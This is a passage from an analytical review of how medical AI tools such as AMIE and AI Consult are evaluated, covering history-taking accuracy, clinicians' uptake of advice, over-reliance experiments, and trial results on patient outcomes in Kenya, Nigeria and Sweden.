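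Some useful discoveries don't appear in an accuracy score either. Two patients turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint recorded when they booked. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study's entry rules excluded both topics, so the analysis left these patients out, although a doctor would probably have wanted to know the real reason for the visit.

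Evaluators also need to count false statements separately from omissions. In one chat, AMIE described a past operation as upcoming, and the supervisor corrected it. Patients can introduce errors too. Sivanathan and colleagues cite tests in which researchers inserted invented details, such as a nonexistent diagnosis, and models elaborated on them in 50% to 82% of cases. A doctor may find it harder to question a patient's mistake when a summary repeats it in confident medical language than when it is in the patient's own words.

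### Missed danger signs

A tool can have high average accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. If ten of 1,000 people with headaches have bleeding around the brain, a tool that misses all ten but correctly rules out bleeding in the other 990 is 99% accurate.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe the kind of patient such a tool might miss. A 41-year-old woman reports a headache that began the day before. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, which is a warning sign of a bleed, and the software does not prompt her for this. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and advises routine follow-up. It has not misread anything she typed, so an evaluator who scored its answer against her typed words alone might find it reasonable.

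The article also reports a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the history from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases in which the models' output indicated that a decision was not yet possible rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models' lists of possible diagnoses did not widen. In a separate study, OpenAI's o1 model outscored physicians on diagnostic reasoning overall, but was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that doctors must not miss.

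The AMIE study could reveal little about this kind of error because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. However, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six. The March preprint described three such cases, including one in which the supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency. Even without the screening, 100 chats would be too few, because an event that does not occur in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of about 3%.

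Counting missed danger signs comes closer to what a triage assistant is for than counting correct diagnoses. But a tool could avoid missing any danger signs by sending everyone to hospital, so evaluators also have to report false alarms. They also need either to use very large samples or to deliberately include dangerous cases, and those cases have to describe symptoms the way real patients do.

### What a model knows and what it draws out of a patient

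Bean and colleagues (2026) compared these two abilities in a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, which Sivanathan and colleagues summarise. The study included 1,298 members of the public and three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When the researchers gave the models prepared medical scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of them. People who worked through the scenarios in conversation with the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group without the AI.

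The models had the same medical knowledge in both tests, but the first score was a very poor guide to the second. Part of the drop of about 60 percentage points occurred because the models often failed to ask for a detail they needed. Another part occurred because the models frequently named the right condition during the conversation, but people left it out of their final decision.

An assistant that questions patients in a clinic should not be expected to show the same fall, because a doctor receives its output and can ask the patient again. The three models are also old by late 2026, and a system such as AMIE is explicitly instructed to look for gaps in the history. The study still gives a strong reason not to treat an examination score as evidence about a tool that talks to patients. AMIE's 90% is better evidence, despite doubts about its reference standard, because AMIE had to obtain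 the information from real patients.

### Expert ratings

Ratings are useful when no test exists or when several answers would be acceptable. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult used them to assess clinicians' notes. In the AMIE study, panels of three physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. The panels found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

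Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the clinicians, who could examine the patient, read the health record and consult AMIE's own chat. To disguise the source, the researchers also cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length. This usually meant shortening AMIE's list, so the raters did not judge the one that the clinicians had received. The disguise was also imperfect, since raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases).

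The larger difficulty is that raters see only what someone wrote down, so a plan can look thorough to them and still be wrong for the patient.

### The Nigerian study: four measures of the same advice

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested that difficulty by having a physician examine the same patients. They studied 660 visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The tool was a form of diagnostic decision support, in which a language model commented on plans by community health workers with a three-year diploma. Each visit went as follows:

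1. A health worker interviewed the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. The language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it where the advice seemed right.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
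5. That evening or the next day, the physician reviewed the test results and rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one followed the AI's advice.

The design is strong because both plans in each pair come from the same health worker and concern the same patient, so any difference between them reflects the response to the feedback. The physician's plan was also independent of the AI, unlike the presumptive diagnoses in Boston. But nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study could not measure any effect on health.

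Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first until late February 2025. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analysed the physicians' ratings only from the 491 later visits, when the order was random. Excluding the earlier visits mattered because physicians tended to judge whichever plan they saw first more harshly. The order's estimated effect on whether they judged a plan to contain any error was about three times that of the AI's advice.

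#### Ratings by physicians who had examined the patient

After receiving the AI's feedback, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of cases, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw much less benefit. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower with the AI's advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of plans that missed a diagnosis stayed at 43%. The share missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%, but the number of tests that physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

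In 51% of cases the physicians judged the two plans equally harmful, and in the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the unassisted one. There was weak evidence that the share of plans that could have done very serious harm was about one percentage point lower with assistance. If that effect is real, it could matter more to patients than the average suggests.

#### Agreement with the physician's plan

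The researchers also compared the health workers' plans directly with the physicians', without asking for anyone's opinion. Before the advice, the health worker's plan included at least one prescription that the physician's did not in 81% of cases. After the advice, this figure was only about one percentage point lower. Differences in diagnoses also barely changed.

To find out why, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the AI's suggestions, which averaged 3.8 per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that agreed with the physician.

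Poor input was part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the AI's suggestions about tests matched the physician's choices more closely. But more than one suggestion per patient still disagreed with the physician's choice. Better history-taking would therefore have improved the advice somewhat without removing the disagreement.

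The comparison assumes that the physician is right, which was not always true. Blood tests suggested anaemia in 10.9% of the patients eligible for that test, and the physicians had failed to order a test for about nine in ten of them. If the AI made a good suggestion that the physician had overlooked, it would count against the AI on this measure.

#### Laboratory tests

The laboratory results, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans, were mixed. With the AI's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. A health worker dropped that one by mistake, since the AI had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment.

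Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. That is 3.7% of the added anaemia tests, compared with about 11% in the study's broad screening, so the AI was not directing tests to the right patients. Neither missed cases nor wrong treatment for the three conditions fell significantly. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and the result might differ at another time of year.

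#### Ratings by academic reviewers

Three doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano gave the most favourable verdict. They had postgraduate training in family and community medicine but had not met the patients. Two of them reviewed each of 59 cases. The researchers had selected these cases because the physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The table shows, in percentage points, how the AI's advice changed each group's ratings for these cases.

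| Judgement of the plan | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any error | Down 15.8 | Down 3.6, not significant |
| Risks short-term harm | Down 12.5 | Down 5.0, not significant |
| Risks long-term harm | Down 8.4 | Down 6.5, not significant |
| Is the less harmful of the two plans | Up 25.4 | Down 7.1, not significant |

The two groups disagreed most clearly about which plan was less harmful. Their estimates of long-term harm were similar, and the physicians' figures are imprecise because there were only 59 patients. The physicians' result for errors is compatible with a fall of up to 13 points. The selected cases also cannot show how academic reviewers would have rated the other patients.

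Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended additional care. They suggest that the academic reviewers, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks of untreated high blood pressure. Alternatively, the physicians had talked to the patients and may have had good reason to expect less benefit. They might have thought that the blood pressure was unrelated to the immediate complaint, was not the patient's priority, or would not respond to the treatment in practice.

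If the academic reviewers were right, the AI identified a serious problem that the physicians undervalued; if the physicians were right, it improved the written plan but did little for the patient. To find out which group was right, researchers would have to follow patients who received each kind of plan.

### Which measures come closest

The information standard depends on a valid measure of information quality. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that many used tasks that did not represent the ability they were meant to measure. Scores on written cases have the same weakness when developers offer them as evidence about an assistant that asks questions.

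When a test can detect a condition, the best available measure is to test everyone with relevant symptoms, whether or not the tool or the doctor suggested it. This finds missed cases as well as false alarms. For most other complaints, the closest substitute is a rating by a clinician who has examined the same patient but not seen the tool's output. The anaemia results show that these clinicians also make mistakes, so evaluators should combine their ratings with tests and later follow-up wherever they can. Ratings by people who read only the notes deserve less weight, although specialists among them may notice long-term risks that a busy clinician overlooks.

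For an assistant that questions patients, evaluators also need to compare its summary with an independent interview of the same patient. They could then count what the assistant left out, what it got wrong and which danger signs it missed. The patients would have to include some who turn out to need emergency care. The AMIE study used real patients and followed them for eight weeks, but it had no independent interview and no emergencies.

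Measuring the quality of the information can take a lot of work and still be inconclusive. The Nigerian study needed a second clinician for every patient, extra laboratory tests and months of work, but it did not clearly establish whether the AI's advice about blood pressure was any good.

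## What clinicians do with the information

Accurate information can change a clinician's decision only if it arrives in time and the clinician reads it, believes it, learns something from it and acts on it. Clinicians can also act on information they should have rejected.

According to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, AI Consult prompted Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, to examine an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day. A single case can't show how often this happens, and studies of many patients found that at least one of these steps often fails.

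### Arriving in time and getting read

In the AMIE clinic study, clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those 60 (27%), they said they had no chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment. The reason was that AMIE ran outside the clinic's record system, and research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues expect automation to fix much of this. It is not known how many clinicians read the summary for the other 38 visits.

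Some clinicians received the summary before the appointment but outside the time they normally set aside for preparation, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. When a trainee saw the patient, staff sent the summary only to the trainee, although a senior doctor oversaw the final plan.

Clinicians may also never ask for the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult than the one in the Kenyan trial. In that version, clinicians had to press a button to get comments, which they did in 47% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

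Even clinicians who open a report may not read it closely. Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, interviewed 14 staff in two Swedish primary care settings about a triage assistant that did not use a large language model. Patients filled in an online questionnaire, and staff received the software's urgency rating and list of possible diagnoses, along with the patient's own description of the problem. Staff often just glanced at the report. Those who read it were mainly interested in the patient's own words and tended to base the consultation on them.

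Interviews with 14 people can't show how common this is. But managers had introduced the software at least three years earlier, so the habit was not simply a reaction to something new.

### Believing the advice

The Swedish staff distrusted the reports for several reasons. A patient's condition might have changed since the questionnaire, some patients had found the questions hard to understand, and important details were sometimes missing. The list of diagnoses could be overwhelming or irrelevant, and did not always fit the clinician's judgement. The staff also did not know of any formal evaluation of the software.

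Some of these are good reasons. A nurse who suspects that a report is out of date should rely on what the patient says now. Disagreement with the clinician's judgement is a weaker reason, because a tool that always matched it would never correct a mistake.

AI Consult lost some of its users' trust by giving advice that did not suit the setting. In *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, clinicians said their confidence fell when, for example, the tool suggested a drug they could not get. It also misread "FGC", an abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude. Such errors were uncommon, and reviewers found false or fabricated content in 3.4% of responses. But Agweyu and colleagues think a minority of poorly suited suggestions led clinicians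 to ignore many of the good ones.

### Learning something new

Advice can be correct and credible but give the clinician no new information. In the AMIE study, clinicians thought the summary had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 of the 44 visits (57%) where they had been able to review it. Including the 16 visits where they had no chance to review it lowers the share to 42%.

These figures are the clinicians' own impressions, which can be too generous. The Nigerian health workers, for example, saw far more benefit than the physicians did. In the PreA trial, the specialists' notes were unchanged, which suggests, as Tao and colleagues argue, that the specialists did not copy the chatbot's report. But there is also no sign in the notes that they learned much from it.

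Reviewers judged that 94% of AI Consult's responses offered some new diagnostic insight. But they could compare the advice only with what the clinician had written, and a busy clinician may have considered a diagnosis without recording it, so the advice was probably new to clinicians less than 94% of the time.

### Acting on it

In the Kenyan safety study, clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 917 of 1,469 encounters (62%), made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%. In one case with major changes, a clinician had assessed a child for a cough and abdominal pain, and the AI flagged long-standing soiling and possible constipation. The clinician examined the child again, added a diagnosis and prescribed laxatives, a diet and a toilet routine.

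Leaving the notes unchanged was often reasonable because many of the original plans were safe. But in 362 encounters (25% of the total), the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. The later trial used a more prominent warning, and Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians fully followed the advice in about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

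Sometimes clinicians accept the information but still cannot act on it. The Swedish software could book patients automatically, but clinics did not always have free appointments. One psychologist saw that a patient had answered "yes" to a question about suicidal thoughts, but did not know the routine and had to call a manager.

### Harmful advice in the Kenyan safety study

For the safety study, a panel of Kenyan doctors read the clinician's original notes, the AI's response and the final notes for each of the 1,469 encounters. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), rating 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable medicines and omitting critical diagnoses.

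The reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and not acted on it in 48. The advice affected the final notes in 67 cases, or 58%. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result. This is encouraging, but with only 67 cases the true rate of harm could still be about 4%.

Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that clinicians did not reliably catch the AI's failures. Together, the two percentages could even suggest that clinicians preferred bad advice to good.

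A likelier explanation is that clinicians mostly kept to their own plans. When the researchers audited the cases that reviewers had rated as major concerns, many were judgement calls. In most, the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, such as an incorrect test or treatment, rather than proposing a harmful action of its own. A clinician could "adopt" an endorsement without changing anything, but acting on beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. The same reluctance to change would raise the first percentage and lower the second.

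This explanation may not cover all 115 cases, because the audit did not include the minor concerns. The count of major concerns is also somewhat uncertain, since one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37. Even if the explanation is right, the endorsements matter, because a clinician who makes a mistake and then gets approval from a second opinion has less reason to reconsider.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what clinicians would have done without the AI. They may have changed some plans for other reasons. They may also have used the tool more often for difficult patients, which would make both the original notes and the advice look worse than they are in ordinary practice.

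### When researchers plant the errors

Experiments can measure over-reliance more directly, because the researchers decide which suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

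Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Clinicians in practice might do better. The experiment deliberately built up trust and then used a high rate of errors, and rating a mammogram is a different task from weighing a list of diagnoses. The difference between experience levels is still a concern for tools like AI Consult, which developers promote partly for places with few specialists. Staff there may benefit most from good advice but also have the most trouble recognising when it is wrong.

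*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that showing them the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce over-reliance and occasionally increases trust in wrong recommendations. The US exemption's requirement that clinicians can review the reasons is therefore only a partial safeguard.

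### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

AMIE gives the doctor a list of diagnoses before the visit, whereas AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared these two orders, AI first or clinician first, using written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

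The trial included 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, who each had an hour to work through up to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned 27 of them to see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The AI could also compare its opinion with the doctor's, pointing out disagreements and criticising each diagnosis.

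Doctors who did not know how each answer had come about scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| Who assessed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The first row comes from the initial answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI. Both ways of using the AI were significantly better than ordinary resources. The overall difference between seeing the AI's answer first and consulting it later was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval about 1 to 16).

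Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's response, the response raised the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 (about 8%) and left it unchanged in 83.

#### A second opinion that is partly an echo

The doctor's answer also influenced the AI, even though the AI was instructed to form an independent view. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the AI had already received the doctor's answer.

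A doctor may take such agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own diagnosis. Something similar may explain the Kenyan audit's results, since AI Consult also worked from the clinician's notes and often endorsed mistakes in them. Developers could reduce the problem by having the software assess the patient's symptoms before it receives the clinician's diagnosis, though it would still depend on the clinician's account of those symptoms.

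#### How far the result carries over

The results seem to favour letting the AI go first, but they depend on how good the AI was. It scored 87% alone, so doctors generally gained by moving towards its answers. The researchers did not plant errors, and an early suggestion from a weaker tool could do more damage. The AI also received a complete written history, examination findings and laboratory results. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

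The trial does show how much the way doctors work with AI can matter. Goh, Gallo and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring in 2024 with an ordinary version of the model. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues attribute the later improvement to the design of the collaboration, because the model alone did about equally well in both trials. Familiarity may also have contributed, since about 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Under either explanation, doctors benefited more from the AI even though its own accuracy had not improved.

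### How well a clinician filters out bad advice

Ideally, clinicians would reject bad advice and follow good advice. In the Kenyan safety study, they provided some protection by not acting on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, but they passed over helpful guidance in 362 encounters. The Nigerian health workers whom Abaluck and colleagues studied also barely distinguished good advice from bad.

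If the Kenyan clinicians had accepted every recommendation, they would have removed more risks than they added, counting each risk equally. This does not justify accepting everything, because one fatal recommendation could outweigh many small improvements, and the reviewers, who had only the notes, may have misjudged which advice was helpful. But it does mean that a clinician's power to overrule the software is not enough to show that the arrangement is safe, since clinicians can reject helpful advice.

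The protection is probably stronger when clinicians know the subject well, have formed their own view and can check the advice quickly. It is weaker for omissions, such as a medicine missing from a summary, because clinicians have nothing to reject. In interviews, clinicians in the AMIE study said the summaries let them spend less of the visit gathering information and more verifying what they had. A doctor's chance of catching an omission depends on how thorough that verification is, which the study did not measure.

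A developer who relies on clinicians to catch errors should therefore test whether they do. Researchers could insert known errors and omissions into summaries of simulated patients and count how many the clinicians find in the time they normally have.

### Whether to blame the tool or its deployment

Some failures come from deployment, meaning how a clinic or hospital introduces the software and fits it into its work. A better AMIE would not have helped the clinicians who never received the email. The Swedish psychologist needed a procedure for suicidal patients, which the clinic should have had ready before it started asking the question.

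The Kenyan clinics all had the same software, but in September 2024 clinicians used it in 81% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and only 41% at Umoja 2. Differences between staff, patients or local management must account for most of that gap. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version of AI Consult and concluded that its results had required designing it to fit clinicians' work and actively encouraging them to use it. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or for the company that runs the clinics, but the variation in use between clinics supports their conclusion.

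Other failures come from the tool. If clinicians stop reading because the list of diagnoses is too long, or because the advice repeatedly doesn't fit local conditions, the developer can change the output. Developers and clinics sometimes share responsibility. AI Consult had no Kenyan treatment guidelines to work from in 2024, and either group could have supplied them.

Clinicians sometimes don't use advice because they already know the answer or have a good reason to reject the suggestion, and these cases don't count against the tool or its deployment. A developer who wants to improve the tool therefore needs to know why clinicians did not use the advice. Software can record whether a summary arrived and whether anyone opened it, which is more reliable than a survey that many clinicians do not return. Finding out whether the summary changed anything takes more effort, because clinicians would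 have to note their plan before and after reading it, at least for a sample of patients, and say why they rejected any advice. The hospital can change how it delivers summaries that clinicians never open. If clinicians read the summaries but keep rejecting the same kind of suggestion, the developer needs to find out whether the suggestion is wrong.

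## Whether better decisions lead to better health

A better decision improves a patient's health only if the original decision would have led to a worse result. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a tool can help clinicians make fewer mistakes without detectably changing patients' health. Two large studies of AI Consult, both carried out in Nairobi in 2025, measured clinicians' decisions and patients' health.

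### Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial

The randomised trial enrolled patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Most had infections or other short-term complaints, and Agweyu and colleagues excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two family doctors then independently judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure related to the original complaint. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew whether the clinical officer had used the AI, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased the result.

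The analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) instead suggested fewer failures with the AI, though the range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

#### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The uneven split of patients across clinics can make a helpful tool look harmful. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that treatment would fail for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline without the tool, and that the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic.

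Treatment would then fail for about 33 of the 1,178 patients in the AI group across the two clinics (2.8%), compared with about 22 of the 986 in the other group (2.2%). The tool would seem to do harm overall, even though it helped at both clinics, because most of the AI group's patients went to the clinic where treatment failed more often.

The researchers' statistical model largely avoids this problem by allowing each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so its result is more credible than the raw comparison. But the trial averaged only six or seven officers per clinic, so chance could easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group, leaving the model with a large imbalance to correct.

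Two further analyses seem to support a benefit. Adjusting for patients' characteristics and officers' experience as well gave a ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

#### What the result rules out

The confidence interval narrowly excludes a halving of treatment failure, the effect the researchers designed the trial to detect. It also excludes an increase of more than 8% in the odds. A second analysis, which allowed the tool's effect to differ between clinics, gave a slightly wider interval of 0.50 to 1.12.

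A smaller benefit could still be worth having. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, though the results are also compatible with no reduction. Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, has about 400,000 visits a year. If the estimate were correct and applied to all of them, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, and the language model fees would be roughly eight US dollars per failure prevented.

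Agweyu and colleagues assumed that the tool would prevent half of all failures, which is a lot to expect of advice that officers can ignore. This assumption was a bigger problem for the precision of their results than the failure rate was. They attribute the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the AI was the 2% they had planned for.

Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show whether the AI affected them. They occurred in 17 patients without the AI and 14 with it, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Detecting a modest difference might have required more than 100,000 patients, so the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

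### Better notes but similar care

The trial found a clear improvement in officers' notes. A panel of family doctors rated the records of 2,000 visits for the quality of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the note as a whole. With the AI, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great on all three. This ratio compares the odds of scoring higher on a rating scale, so it does not mean that 70% more patients received the right diagnosis.

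Some of the improvement may have been only in the notes. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which could make a note more thorough even if they examined and treated the patient the same way. In the Nigerian study, reviewers who read only the notes saw more benefit than physicians who had examined the same patients.

Agweyu and colleagues also measured how officers handled several specific problems. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant.

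| What officers did | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed an antibiotic to a patient with a fever | 79% | 76% |
| Used or withheld antibiotics correctly for a patient with a fever | 46% | 42% |
| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure in an adult | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 24% | 17% |
| Diagnosed malnutrition in a young child assessed for it | 36% | 38% |
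| Referred such a child to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% |

Some of these comparisons involved too few patients to reveal even a fairly large improvement. The result for new diagnoses of high blood pressure is more informative because it covers about 2,800 adults in each group. Its confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 8% in the odds of a diagnosis. If the AI had often alerted officers to high blood pressure they would otherwise have missed, the number of diagnoses should have risen.

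After adjustment, average spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the AI, while running the model cost four cents per patient. Officers gave antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so those using the AI may have chosen cheaper ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the four cents exclude other costs of owning and maintaining the software.

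#### The review of red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. It judged the advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 3.1% and clearly so in 1.1%. Officers fully followed only about 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%.

The panel thought the officer's response to the advice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases, though officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down. If the panel was broadly right, most of the advice in the trial was good, but officers seldom followed it in full. The trial therefore measured what patients gain when a clinic installs the tool and lets officers decide how to use it, which may be less than they would gain if officers followed more of the advice.

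### Common errors and rare harm

Korom and colleagues had studied nearly the same version of AI Consult at 15 of the clinics from late January to mid-April 2025, just before the trial. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, and a panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the AI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

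In the main part of the study, clinicians with the AI made fewer errors of every kind that the doctors rated:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so it does not explain these results, but longer notes could have inflated them. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where writing more down is most likely to raise the rating.

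#### Why fewer errors may not change how patients feel

The published reductions imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, only 4.3% of those who answered in the group without the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it. This difference was not statistically significant.

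Most of the treatment errors therefore cannot have stopped patients from feeling better within eight days. Only about 39% of patients answered the call, but that conclusion would change only if a very large number of the others were unwell. Some errors may do harm later, as when a clinician leaves high blood pressure untreated. Many other errors probably made little difference to patients who were going to recover anyway. Even a perfect tool could have improved the eight-day figure by only 4.3 percentage points.

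Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the later trial, gives a similar explanation in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Many conditions in primary care clear up on their own, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may have only a small effect on outcomes.

A small average effect could still include a few patients who benefit greatly. In the earlier study, Penda also ran AI Consult for the comparison group, recording its alerts without displaying them. A young adult in that group with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died after the software had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had recommended oxygen. The alerts were unreliable at that early stage, so the clinician may never have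 seen them. Nobody can know whether following the software's advice would have saved either patient, and two cases cannot establish an effect on mortality. But the results of a survey of how patients feel after a week would barely change if a tool prevented such deaths.

#### Differences between the two Nairobi studies

Penda pushed clinicians harder to use the tool in the earlier study. Managers coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to help, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

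Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. During the earlier study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but did not fall similarly in the other group. The trial began four days after that study ended, so some officers assigned to work without the AI had probably just spent weeks using it. If they remembered what they had learned, the trial's two groups would have been more alike, making any benefit of the tool harder to detect.

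### Tools aimed at one condition

When a tool looks for one disease, researchers know in advance which outcome to count. The largest trial of this kind randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

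Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

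ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the results are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%, so they do not prove that the AI prevents these cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did.

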